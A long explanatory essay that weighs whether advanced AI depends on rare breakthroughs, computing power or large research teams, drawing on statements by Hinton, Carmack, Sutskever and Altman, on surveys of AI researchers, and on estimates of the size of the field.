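Some of the researchers who made deep learning work doubted that it was enough. In September 2017 Hinton said he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation, the method behind most of the field's recent success. It works backwards from a network's error to calculate how each connection should change. Hinton had co-authored a famous paper on it in 1986. *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (LeVine, 2017) reports that Hinton placed his hopes in a graduate student who would be "deeply suspicious of everything I have said."

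This is a version of the breakthrough view, but like McCarthy in 2004, Hinton wanted someone young who would ignore the field's fashions, rather than another Einstein. He would be right only if back-propagation were a dead end that established researchers had invested too much in to abandon. Other scientists at the same conference said it would keep a central role, and so far they have been right. Companies still train their models with back-propagation, and those models have improved enormously. Still, Hinton had no obvious motive to exaggerate, because he was criticising the work that had made him famous.

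By October 2020 Hinton sounded quite different, telling MIT Technology Review that deep learning would be able to do everything but needed "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs" and a massive increase in scale. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned. Hinton compared this with about 100 trillion connections in the human brain, nearly 600 times as many.

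Hinton's example of a conceptual breakthrough was the transformer, a much lower standard than the work of Newton or Einstein. If AI needs several more ideas of that size, a large field can reasonably expect to find them, and exceptional individuals matter less. Hinton particularly wanted advances in reasoning. OpenAI's o1, which uses reinforcement learning to get a language model to reason at length before it answers, is arguably one. In 2020 he predicted that progress would need both ideas and scale. There have since been both, so his forecast has held up well, but we can't tell from it which of the two was scarcer.

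Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Towards Data Science's *Why a major AI Revolution is coming* reports that at a conference in 2020 he named three challenges for deep learning: learning from fewer labelled examples, learning to reason, and learning to plan complex sequences of actions. One remedy discussed there was self-supervised learning, which LeCun had long promoted. A self-supervised system needs no labels because it learns by predicting missing parts of its data.

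Language models learn this way, by predicting text, so a method LeCun favoured has partly solved one of his challenges. But he does not consider them a viable path to human-level intelligence, according to *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), in the French business magazine Alliancy. If he is right, their progress in reasoning and planning will stop before it reaches human level. Each year of improvement makes that somewhat less likely, but an approach can improve for a long time and still fall short.

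### Carmack's small program

Carmack is a programmer who became famous for video games such as *Doom* and later worked on rockets and virtual reality. He founded Keen Technologies in 2022 to work on AGI. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A* in early 2023, he said the field seemed to be "a half-dozen more insights" away from the equivalent of a biological mind. He thought one person could write the finished program, because it would take only a few tens of thousands of lines of code. A web browser takes 20 to 30 million, more than anyone could type in a lifetime.

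Like Byrnes, Carmack bases his argument on the genome. A person's DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, and he estimates that the part describing the brain takes up about 40 megabytes. He adds that systems such as GPT-3 have only thousands of lines of code, not counting the large software frameworks they depend on.

The 40-megabyte figure from the genome is a looser limit than it sounds, since it allows about a million lines of code at forty characters a line. Carmack says the genome is not tightly coded, so the real program could be far shorter, but the short programs behind existing AI systems are better evidence for his estimate. A program's length is also a poor guide to how long it takes to discover. Thousands of people might still need a century to find a short program, with most of them spending their time ruling out other short ones.

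Carmack's account of how he entered the field fits the workforce view fairly well. He asked Sutskever what to read and got a list of about forty papers, which Sutskever said covered 90% of what mattered. Carmack read them all and found that most of the important techniques were relatively simple. Few people program as well as Carmack, but if an outsider can learn most of the field from forty papers, many other talented engineers could presumably do the same.

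Carmack gives a different reason for working alone, which is that he thinks the large laboratories suffer from "groupthink" because they recruit from the same academic pool and pursue the same ideas. When one company released an image generator, others followed within months. He describes himself as a random test point, searching where the others are not. This includes research from the 1970s to the 1990s, which he thinks may have failed only because the computers were too slow.

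Carmack said that the "smart money" was on a team of researchers, that it would be hubris to expect to beat OpenAI and DeepMind, and that he had perhaps a couple of percent chance at something worth trillions of dollars. He never told his investors that he was likely to succeed. But a 2% chance of a trillion dollars is worth $20 billion on average, a thousand times the $20 million he had raised. People can therefore sensibly fund a lone researcher even if they think a large team will probably succeed first, so the existence of companies like Keen is poor evidence for the breakthrough view.

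He gave a 60% chance of clear "signs of life" from AGI by 2030 and a 95% chance by 2050. He meant a system that most people would recognise as intelligent, conscious and roughly on a human level, even if it had no great economic effect yet. It is too early to judge the forecast. In 2025 he was still working on basic problems. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) describes a talk in which he presented a robot that plays a real Atari console with a camera and a mechanical joystick. He argued that researchers had become too comfortable with simulations that pause until the program acts. Most of the visible progress since his interview has come from the large teams he was betting against.

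### Sutskever's age of research

Sutskever made the most detailed recent case that ideas are scarce. He helped to write AlexNet, the program that won ImageNet in 2012, worked on GPT-3, and was chief scientist at OpenAI before he co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 he told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, when people tried many things to see what would work. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies knew that adding data and computing power to an existing recipe would give better results. He said companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money, whereas nobody can guarantee what a researcher will come up with.

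Sutskever thinks this period is ending. The supply of training text is finite, and he doubts that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He concludes that the field has returned to research, now with big computers.

Sutskever believes the missing idea concerns generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models are a more extreme version of the first. They score well on difficult tests, yet when a user asks one to fix a bug, it may introduce a second bug and then bring back the first.

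Sutskever infers that the brain uses some better general principle of learning, because people learn mathematics and programming from relatively little data and evolution had no time to prepare them for either. He accepts that evolution gave people a head start that helps them learn to see and move quickly, since our ancestors did both for hundreds of millions of years. His argument supports Byrnes's conclusion with different evidence, although he adds that neurons may do more computation than people think, which would make the principle harder to exploit.

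Sutskever blames the shortage of new ideas on scaling, which he says "sucked out all the air in the room" and led everyone to do the same thing, until there were more companies than ideas. He says researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but not the computers to prove them, whereas researchers now have the computers. He points out that AlexNet used two GPUs, the chips used for training, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. He guesses that two of today's chips would match those 64.

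Patel objected that the transformer became famous only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and he asked how SSI would know which of fifty ideas was the next transformer. This is a serious problem for Sutskever's argument. His examples show that some successful ideas took little computing power to test, but a laboratory also needs computing power to test the ideas that fail.

Sutskever replied that SSI had raised $3 billion, and that its larger rivals spend much of their money on running products for customers and divide the rest among many projects. Patel mentioned estimates that OpenAI spends $5 to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, which is more than SSI has raised. Sutskever answered that results depend on what a company does with its computing power. He may be right, but his argument relies on better research taste making up for less money, and outsiders cannot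 check whose taste is better until somebody succeeds.

His description of his own taste shows how hard this would be to check. He looks for beauty, simplicity and the right kind of inspiration from the brain. These qualities give him a belief he can keep even when experiments contradict it, since a good idea may fail only because of a bug in the code. That confidence helps when the idea is right, but it could also lead a researcher to spend years on a wrong one.

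The interview also suggests that exceptional ability may matter only for the first discovery. Sutskever expects that when one company builds a system that learns as a person does, the others will not know how it works, but they will know it is possible and try to work it out. He thinks they will eventually converge on similar methods. This resembles what Carmack saw with image generators. If competent teams can reproduce nearly anything within months or years of seeing it, then good researchers are common, but those who can be first with an unproven idea are rare.

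Sutskever estimated that a system that learns as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away. Ten months later, results on ARC, a series of tests created by François Chollet, provided some evidence against him. Larson describes ARC as an attempt to measure how well a system can infer rules and solve new problems from very few examples, which is close to what Sutskever said models lacked. When the latest version appeared in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%, though people can solve all the tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that by September OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions.

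This is fast progress on the weakness he identified, but he could reasonably say that it proves little. He had suggested in the interview that companies design their training to do well on tests, and Larson says that researchers have raised ARC scores by targeting the test, without giving the systems common sense. Sutskever's view is also hard to refute with good results of any kind, because The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. The clearest evidence against this would be a human-level system built without any new principle of learning.

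His company, SSI, has no product and less money than its rivals, so it needs investors and recruits to accept his view that a company with good ideas can beat one with more computing power. He may well be sincere, since he chose this strategy for SSI and turned down Meta's offer to buy it. But he declined to describe his ideas, saying that researchers can no longer discuss such things freely, so nobody outside SSI can evaluate them.

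### Altman on how many people could do it

In August 2025 Altman, the head of OpenAI, told CNBC that companies were competing for a small number of researchers because they hoped that a few algorithmic ideas remained between them and superintelligence, and that a "medium-sized handful of people" could figure them out. Although this sounds like the breakthrough view, Altman thought companies could probably find many thousands of such people, and that perhaps tens or hundreds of thousands in the world were capable of the work (Ma 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). He said that some companies had decided to pursue "a few shiny names" instead.

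Altman therefore accepts that ideas may be missing but denies that only exceptional people could find them. If he is right, talent is available in the weaker sense that the people exist, although many may be working on something else. A company could then make progress by looking for them more widely and training them.

His estimate also makes the competition for famous researchers harder to explain. If 100,000 people are equally capable, it makes little sense for a company to pay fifty of them a fortune each. High pay makes more sense if the best researchers are much better than the rest, or if they already know methods that outsiders would have to rediscover. Altman himself mentioned a third explanation, the amount companies spend on computing power. If a laboratory spends billions on machines, someone who helps it use them slightly better can be worth an enormous salary, even if plenty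 of other people could learn to do the job.

Altman had an interest in saying that talent was plentiful. Meta was trying to hire his researchers, with offers that he said reached $100 million, and their departure would be less worrying if many others could replace them. When describing OpenAI's own recruits, he emphasised how rare they were. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025), he says that in its early days the company's goal of building AGI put off 99% of the world and left only "the really talented, original thinkers."

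The two remarks could both be true. One percent of the world's population is still about 80 million people, and the early recruits needed the courage to join an unfashionable project as well as the ability to do the work. Courage is less important now that the project is fashionable. Still, he gave no method for his estimate of hundreds of thousands, and he made it during a hiring contest.

Thirteen months later, Altman described AI itself as a source of talent. Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026) quotes him as saying that with GPT-6 Astra, anyone who wants to start a company has "genius-level employees in every area of expertise." He was promoting a new product, and his examples were small businesses and custom software, which need far less originality than a new theory of learning. If the claim were literally true of AI research, the number of humans capable of that research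 would matter little.

In interviews, fewer researchers credit progress to large teams than to ideas or computing power. Carmack mentions the large-team view only as the one well-informed people would bet on, and he also gives a reason to doubt it. When he spoke, thousands of programmers were adding abilities to voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and he expected most of their code to be thrown away. Like the staff of Cyc, they were working on an approach that could not lead to general intelligence. However, the field can tolerate a few failures on this scale when other large teams are trying something else.

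Sutskever made a more general objection to relying on the number of researchers. When Patel asked about forecasts in which a million copies of Sutskever work in parallel, he replied that the returns would diminish, because progress needs people who think differently from one another. This reasoning also applies to human researchers who have all read the same forty papers.

### Did people change their minds?

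In 2017 Hinton quoted the physicist Max Planck's remark that science advances one funeral at a time. If AI changed this way, older researchers kept their opinions and younger ones with different opinions replaced them.

Brooks noted in 2019 that many newer entrants to AI had faith in computing power. Sutton recalls that the chess researchers who had relied on human knowledge "were not good losers" and insisted that brute force was not a general strategy. OpenAI selected its first employees partly for their belief that AGI was achievable. Hinton said in 2020 that it was hard to find anyone who disagreed with his views from the 1980s, but he named a friend, Hector Levesque, who still believed in programming intelligence with symbols.

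But some people clearly did change their minds. The switch to deep learning at ImageNet took a single year, too little time for a generation of researchers to retire. Gwern did not expect GPT-3 to do so well, and then became one of the best-known advocates of scaling. Hinton went from wanting to throw away back-propagation to saying that deep learning would do everything. Sutskever moved in the other direction, from building some of the largest models to looking for a new principle.

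Researchers seem to adopt new methods quickly once the results are good enough, but they are slower to change their minds about whether another idea is needed. Hinton wanted new ideas in both 2017 and 2020. Brooks complained in 2019 that networks need billions of examples where a person needs a handful. Sutskever made much the same complaint in 2025 about very different systems. The kind of idea people have in mind has changed more. McCarthy wrote of Newton and Einstein, while Hinton wanted a few more advances like the transformer and Carmack wanted half a dozen insights that would make sense to a good engineer.

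These are the opinions of a few famous people, and journalists tend to interview those with striking theories or new companies. Journalists are less likely to interview a researcher who expects human-level AI to come from a decade of debugging by ten thousand colleagues, even if many others in the field would agree.

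## What do surveys of AI researchers show?

On average, AI researchers surveyed have said that cheaper computing contributed more to AI's recent progress than extra research effort did. When they describe their own projects, though, they worry more about a shortage of talent and data than about a shortage of computing power. In one 2025 survey, about three quarters of respondents doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. None of these surveys included a question about whether AI needs a stroke of genius, so the results are only indirect evidence about McCarthy's view.

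### Which inputs mattered most?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led four large surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 edition. Grace and her colleagues wrote to people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading conferences or in a leading journal, and offered them $50 to respond. Of the 18,459 people they reached, 2,778 (15%) replied. The 2022 edition had about a quarter as many participants, and the 2016 and 2022 editions drew on only two of the conferences.

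Grace and colleagues asked respondents to estimate how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade if only half as much of a given input had been available. The five inputs were researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computation, work on larger and more accessible training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms.

An answer of 50% for researcher effort would mean that progress is proportional to effort. An answer of 30% would mean that half the effort could have produced 70% of the progress, perhaps because researchers often repeat each other's work. Economists have tried to estimate this effect from data on past research, but the survey respondents gave their impressions.

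On average, respondents thought that a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed AI the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. This seems to favour the resources view, but Grace and colleagues stress that the five inputs came out fairly close together. Respondents thought all five had contributed substantially, which the authors take as evidence against the common story that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress.

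The wording may explain part of the ranking. Respondents had to imagine half as much researcher effort in the ordinary sense, but computing costs that fell about half as far on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a dollar bought 100 times as much computation at the end of the decade as at the start. Half of that on a logarithmic scale is a tenfold improvement, because 10 times 10 is 100. By the end of the imagined decade, the field would then have had half of its actual research effort but only a tenth of its actual computing power per dollar. A 90% cut would very likely do more damage than a 50% cut.

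Some respondents probably misunderstood the question. Grace and colleagues received far more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and few people who work in AI can believe what those answers literally mean. For researcher effort, 0% means that half of all the work on AI made no difference, and 100% means that the field would have achieved nothing with half the effort.

An answer to the question also doesn't show whether a respondent holds the breakthrough view or the workforce view, because the question leaves open which researchers are missing. If a random half of the field had worked on something else, about half of the most gifted people would have been missing too. So someone who credits all progress to a few dozen geniuses and someone who credits the whole profession could both answer 50%.

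Grace and colleagues kept the awkward wording about computing costs to match earlier surveys, but they do not compare the 2023 answers with those from 2016 or 2022. AI Impacts collected answers for the latest edition in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, but it is unclear whether that edition kept the question. The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) covers the results on timing, risk and the best pace of development in detail, but does not mention halved inputs. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies (10%), and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

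In another survey of experts, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), 51.2% of participants expected unlimited computing resources to at least double the pace of AI research. The paper emphasises the broad agreement that more computing power would help. But if nearly half of the participants expected less than a doubling even with unlimited computing power, they must have thought that something else would soon hold research back. They gave these answers before GPT-3, when the benefits of scale were much less obvious.

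### What holds back researchers' own projects?

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed more than 400 AI researchers about how they used computing power and how much a lack of it constrained them. The survey ran in June and July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, according to the materials in CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*. CSET published its report in 2023 as *The Main Resource Is the Human*.

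*Resource Democratization*, by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, analysed more than 500 responses to the same survey and found that researchers were more concerned about limits on talent and data than about access to computing power. Academic and industry researchers gave similar answers, although many people had assumed that universities lacked computing power while companies had plenty. The exception was researchers who already used a lot of computing power, who said they needed more.

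That exception is important for human-level AI. Most AI researchers do not train the largest models. They may study medical images, improve a small robot or prove theorems about learning, and often need only a modest number of chips. Micah Musser, the lead author of the CSET report, argued in an opinion article that policy should suit the field as a whole, and not just "a few important but anomalous language models". This is sensible advice for a government that wants to support AI research in general. But if human-level AI comes from the largest models, the answers of heavy users of computing power matter most, and those users wanted more of it.

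A project can also be short of staff without the field being short of talent. For example, a university laboratory might fail to hire a good engineer because companies pay three times as much, and its director would truthfully report that talent is the problem. If an engineer left a company to join the laboratory, the vacancy would move to the company, and the field would have as many engineers as before. Many laboratories could report such shortages even if the total number of engineers had little effect on how fast AI advances.

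The CSET survey could also miss a real shortage of talent. A laboratory may fill every post it can afford while progress across the field depends on an idea that nobody has had. Its staff would not describe this as a talent shortage, because they cannot advertise for the person who will have the idea. The CSET answers are therefore much better evidence about trained skill than about rare ability.

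Researchers' answers depended on the question even when they were asked about their own work. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race* reports that over three quarters gave trouble getting enough computing power as a reason for revising projects. They could still be more concerned about talent, because a team short of machines can train a smaller model, while a team with nobody able to run the experiment may never start.

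CSET also asked which of five factors had contributed most to AI progress over the previous ten years, and which would contribute most over the next ten. The choices were data, computing power, algorithms, the number of researchers and the level of support for AI projects. According to Gilbert + Tobin, 59% chose computing power for the past but only 40% chose it for the future, with more people expecting algorithms to contribute most. So researchers could worry more about talent than computing power in their own work and still believe that computing power had contributed most to AI progress.

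CSET warned that self-interest and self-importance might have influenced these answers. People who develop algorithms may want to believe that algorithms are about to become more important. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked which occupations would be among the last that machines could fully take over. Respondents named computer and mathematical jobs more often than any other category, which may reflect the same attitude, though they may simply know more about the difficulties of their own work. Self-importance also cannot explain everything, because respondents to that survey ranked researcher effort near the bottom of the five inputs.

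### Do researchers think new ideas are needed?

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports some results of electronic votes held at the fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Dartmouth in 2006. Only 5 of 89 voters thought that people already understood the basic operations of the human brain well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. About half thought that this understanding would take more than fifty years or never come, although AI may not need such an understanding of the brain.

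In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed attendees of conferences on the theory of AI or on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. Of about 549 people, 170 (31%) replied. The survey asked which research approaches might contribute the most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Such a machine is an easier target than human-level AI, because it leaves out some jobs and does not require the skill of the best humans.

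Respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked. Methods that were "currently completely unknown" were chosen by 32.5%, compared with 37.3% for faster hardware, 39.6% for artificial neural networks and 47.9% for cognitive science, the most common choice. The most-cited authors did not differ significantly from the other groups on any of these.

Respondents who chose unknown methods made a weaker claim than McCarthy's. They said that something nobody has thought of might be among the largest contributions, but they may also have believed that existing methods could succeed. Some people who expected surprises, though, may have thought it pointless to tick a box for a method they could not describe.

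The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a report in which a panel of 24 experienced researchers examined 17 topics in AI (AAAI, 2025). According to van der Weij's summary of the results in a forum post, 76% considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI.

This is strong evidence that most of these respondents thought something was missing, though they may have disagreed about what. The Decoder reports that 60% wanted at least half of the methods to be symbolic, meaning they use explicit rules and logic, as McCarthy's programs did. Researchers have worked on such methods since the 1950s, so someone who wants to combine them with neural networks may be asking for difficult engineering rather than an undiscovered principle.

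The result is also compatible with the better version of the resources view. Scott Alexander, for example, could agree with the 76% without believing that talent is scarce. The panel named many of the weaknesses, including poor long-term planning, an inability to keep learning and the lack of a structured memory of past events. A large field can at least divide up problems it can name, even if they are very hard to solve.

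AI systems have improved a great deal since then, but a small poll from October 2026 suggests that many researchers still think a new idea is needed. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that the publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had contributed to papers on AI and machine learning. Of these, 52.4% said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said that current methods were enough, and 26.2% said that they might be. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points on the first figure.

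The drop from 76% to 52% is poor evidence that researchers changed their minds. AAAI asked whether scaling was likely to work, while Cybernews asked whether a breakthrough was necessary and offered a middle answer. Cybernews also defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. This definition requires less than "any intellectual task", and 22.3% of respondents thought such a system already existed.

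The Cybernews answers show how little people may mean by "fundamental breakthrough". About 68 of the 103 respondents thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and about 54 thought it needed a breakthrough, so at least 19 must have held both views. Some of them may have answered carelessly. The rest presumably expect the breakthrough soon, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it depends on a person as rare as Newton.

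### Who is missing from the surveys?

Most respondents work outside the companies that build the largest models. Only 19% of the AAAI sample came from companies of any kind, and 67% were academics. AI Impacts finds participants through their publications, but the leading companies now publish less in the venues it searches. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors think it probably underrepresents researchers at those companies.

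Those researchers can see things that outsiders can't, such as whether a project speeds up when it gets ten more people or a thousand more chips. But they also have more to gain from particular answers, as Altman did when he called talent plentiful. A survey that included more of them would be better informed but not necessarily more objective.

Eminent researchers are also less likely to answer. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), people with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. On the breakthrough view, these are some of the people whose opinions about missing ideas should count most. AI Impacts found that seniority made little difference to answers about extreme risk, but it may make more difference to answers about talent.

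Low response rates are normal in surveys of many busy experts. Grace and colleagues described their survey vaguely in the invitations so that it would not especially attract people with strong opinions, and they found no sign of a large bias on the questions they checked. Still, nobody can fully rule out a difference between the 15% who answered and the 85% who did not.

### Has opinion changed?

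AI researchers now expect very capable AI much sooner than they did in 2016. AI Impacts asked them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a stricter standard than human-level AI because it includes physical work and cost. Respondents gave this standard a 50% chance of being met by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the December 2024 survey.

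The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared and the forecast date moved thirteen years earlier. The success of an existing method would have given researchers less reason to revise their forecasts if they thought human-level AI depended entirely on an unpredictable insight, so the change suggests that many were paying more attention to visible results than to a missing idea. But they did not give their reasons, and an earlier date could also reflect more money, more researchers or greater confidence that somebody will have the idea.

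Small differences in wording can have larger effects than these changes over time. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task and others when they would be able to do every occupation. The answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, though the two dates should be close together. Among people asked about tasks, those who named a year for a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. It is therefore risky to compare the AAAI and Cybernews results with each other or with the survey of 2012 and 2013.

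In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. Each time, the median respondent gave the argument roughly an even chance of being broadly correct. In 2023, 29% considered it likely or quite likely to be correct, and 47% unlikely or quite unlikely. The sceptics may have thought that computing power would limit AI systems doing research, or that huge numbers of these systems would mostly duplicate each other's work.

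There is no comparable series on whether AI needs a genius, because neither Michie's poll nor any later survey included the question. The closest is a question about massive new funding in the small study by Baum and the Goertzels. Researchers today may well be less inclined than McCarthy was to think that AI needs another Einstein, but nobody knows how many of his colleagues agreed with him, so a new survey would have no earlier results for comparison.

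## How many people can do this work, and how scarce are the best?

Estimates of how many people can do AI research range from about 50 to more than 500,000, depending on the year and the definition. The smallest recent figures cover people who have already trained a leading model, so they partly reflect how few companies can afford to train one. Some of these people have been offered extraordinarily high pay, but this is weak evidence of exceptional talent, because a company with a very large computing budget has good reason to pay that much even for someone only slightly better than the next candidate.

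### Counting the field

AI grew quickly in the 1970s, although many people remember it as a decade of decline. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* measures this growth by the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Many of them did not do AI research. The group's bulletin later described a few prominent laboratories, many smaller ones, and people scattered across other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them.

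Counts like this become misleading when researchers change which conferences they attend. The American AI association's annual conference drew 5,400 people in 1986, according to Jeffrey Stone, and about 6,290 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That small increase understates AI's growth because many researchers had moved to other conferences. NeurIPS, which began as a neural network conference, drew 26,380 people in 2025.

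Counting authors, by contrast, can overstate the number of researchers. In the early 2010s, Jonah Sinick and a co-author at MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, found about 260,000 AI authors in Microsoft's database of academic papers. That total counts someone who wrote one paper as a student the same as someone who has worked on AI for thirty years.

In January 2014 Yoshua Bengio gave a far smaller number for deep learning, estimating that the world had only about 50 experts, many of them still graduate students, according to MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014). But the same month, in Businessweek's *The Race to Buy the Human Brains Behind Deep Learning Machines* (2014), the head of Microsoft Research said that Microsoft alone had 70 full-time deep learning experts, and that three years earlier it had four. The two men must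 have defined "expert" differently. Bengio probably meant people who could advance the method, and the head of Microsoft Research people who could use it.

IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018) describes several estimates by Element AI, a Montreal company that Bengio helped to start. In 2017 the company estimated that fewer than 10,000 people could build machine learning systems, based on a search for people who had been active at academic AI conferences in the previous seven years. In 2018 it searched LinkedIn for people who had earned a doctorate since 2015, mentioned terms such as "deep learning" and could program, and found about 22,000. Including older doctorates raised the total to as many as 90,000, so this one filter changed the estimate by a factor of about four.

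The company also counted about 5,000 people who were publishing and presenting at conferences. A year later it found 22,400 conference authors, according to VentureBeat (2019). Its chief executive, Jean-François Gagné, called the growth in the talent pool dramatic. But Element AI (2019) had expanded its survey from three conferences to 21, which may explain much of the growth.

Tencent, the Chinese internet company, estimated in December 2017 that there were 200,000 to 300,000 AI researchers and practitioners worldwide. Slashdot's *Tencent Says There Are Only 300,000 AI Engineers Worldwide* quotes a report that called such figures "unavoidably speculative", because Tencent gave little detail about how it reached them. Tencent wrote the study with a recruitment website, which benefits when employers worry about finding staff. Element AI had a similar incentive, since customers who cannot hire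 experts are more likely to pay for outside help. Gagné said he wanted to persuade governments and universities to train more people.

The largest recent count, from Stanford HAI, covers people who have produced research, datasets or new models. It found 220,520 of them in the United States in 2025, and its figures for 21 countries add up to about 523,000. The count excludes China, which produced more AI publications in 2024 than either the United States or Europe, so the world total must be considerably higher. About 42% of those in the United States, or roughly 93,000 people, have doctorates. In 2018 Element AI found 9,010 researchers with doctorates there, according to BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration*. The tenfold difference reflects both growth and a looser definition, but it is unclear how much each contributed.

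Counting papers accepted by selective conferences is a reasonable way to compare countries in one year, but a poor way to find out whether exceptional researchers have become more common. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) treats papers accepted by NeurIPS as a sample of roughly the top fifth of the field. The conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022, but its acceptance rates imply that submissions also rose, from about 6,600 to 10,400. If a conference accepts about a quarter of submissions, it will accept more papers whenever it receives more, whether or not the newcomers are any better.

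Publications are also a poorer guide than they used to be to the companies that build the largest models. Stanford HAI reports that industry's contributions to the 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, while industry's share of important new models kept growing. Some of the world's best researchers may be missing from counts of authors because their employers keep their work secret.

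### People who have trained a leading model

The number falls sharply when the definition requires more than a degree or a publication. According to CSET, Element AI thought only about a quarter of the 22,000 researchers it counted, or about 5,500 people, knew the technology well enough to help a team turn research into an application. Chen reports in *China's AI dreams stymied by shortage of talent* that Tencent considered fewer than 1,000 people capable of steering the direction of AI research.

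The best-known low estimate comes from Naveen Rao, an executive at the data company Databricks. People often quote him as saying that only a couple of hundred people in the world can do the most advanced work. The remark seems to come from an article about the shortage of AI staff, probably from early 2024, which OODA Loop reproduces. Rao said Databricks had no trouble finding software engineers. But he wanted people who had trained large language models from scratch or could help solve difficult problems such as hallucinations, where a model makes things up, and he thought there "might be only a couple of hundred people" qualified.

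His estimate of a couple of hundred people was a guess about his own hiring problem. In The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024), the interviewer asked Rao whether fewer than 1,000 researchers could build a new frontier model (one as good as the best available), and Rao said yes. That answer is consistent with a couple of hundred, but also with 900. Stephen Pimentel later used the estimate of a couple of hundred in The Blaze's *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future. What do they want?* to argue that progress depends on human genius.

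Rao's definition mostly measures experience. Very few people have commanded an aircraft carrier, mainly because there are very few carriers. Likewise, only a handful of companies can pay to train a leading language model, and each has a limited number of senior jobs on the project. If twice as many companies trained such models, more people would meet Rao's definition without anyone becoming cleverer. His figure can be compatible with Sam Altman's guess that tens or hundreds of thousands of people are capable of the work, partly because Rao was mostly counting people who had already done it.

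Experience spreads as more companies train models. MoClaw, a software vendor, estimates that the number of people in North America working on foundation models (the large general models behind most AI products) grew from fewer than 500 before 2023 to more than 8,000 by mid-2026. It also thinks these people now vary much more in quality. The numbers are rough guesses, but an increase is plausible.

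It is less clear whether the number of exceptional people has grown. Tencent in 2017 and Rao in 2024 both put the top group below 1,000, although the field grew a great deal in between. Perhaps the number of people with exceptional ability is fixed, and all the growth was among less able researchers. But people also tend to reserve words like "top" for a small group, however large or capable the field is.

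The main counts are as follows.

| Date | Definition | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Members of SIGART, including people outside AI research | 1,241 | *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* |
| 1977 | People registered for the main international AI conference | Nearly 1,000 | *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* |
| 1978 | Members of SIGART | 3,500 | *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* |
| Early 2010s | Authors listed under AI in Microsoft's database | 260,000 | Sinick |
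| 2014 | Deep learning experts worldwide, in Bengio's judgement | About 50 | MIT Technology Review |
| 2014 | Full-time deep learning experts at Microsoft, in its own judgement | 70 | Businessweek |
| 2017 | People active at academic AI conferences in the previous seven years | Under 10,000 | IndustryWeek |
| 2017 | AI researchers and practitioners of all kinds | 200,000 to 300,000 | IndustryWeek |
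| 2017 | People able to steer the direction of AI research | Under 1,000 | Chen |
| 2018 | People with AI skills on LinkedIn and a doctorate since 2015 | 22,000 | IndustryWeek |
| 2018 | People with AI skills on LinkedIn and a doctorate from any year | Up to 90,000 | IndustryWeek |
| 2018 | Authors at 21 AI conferences | 22,400 | VentureBeat |
| 2022 | Authors at five leading conferences or in a leading journal whom a survey could reach | 18,459 | Grace and colleagues |
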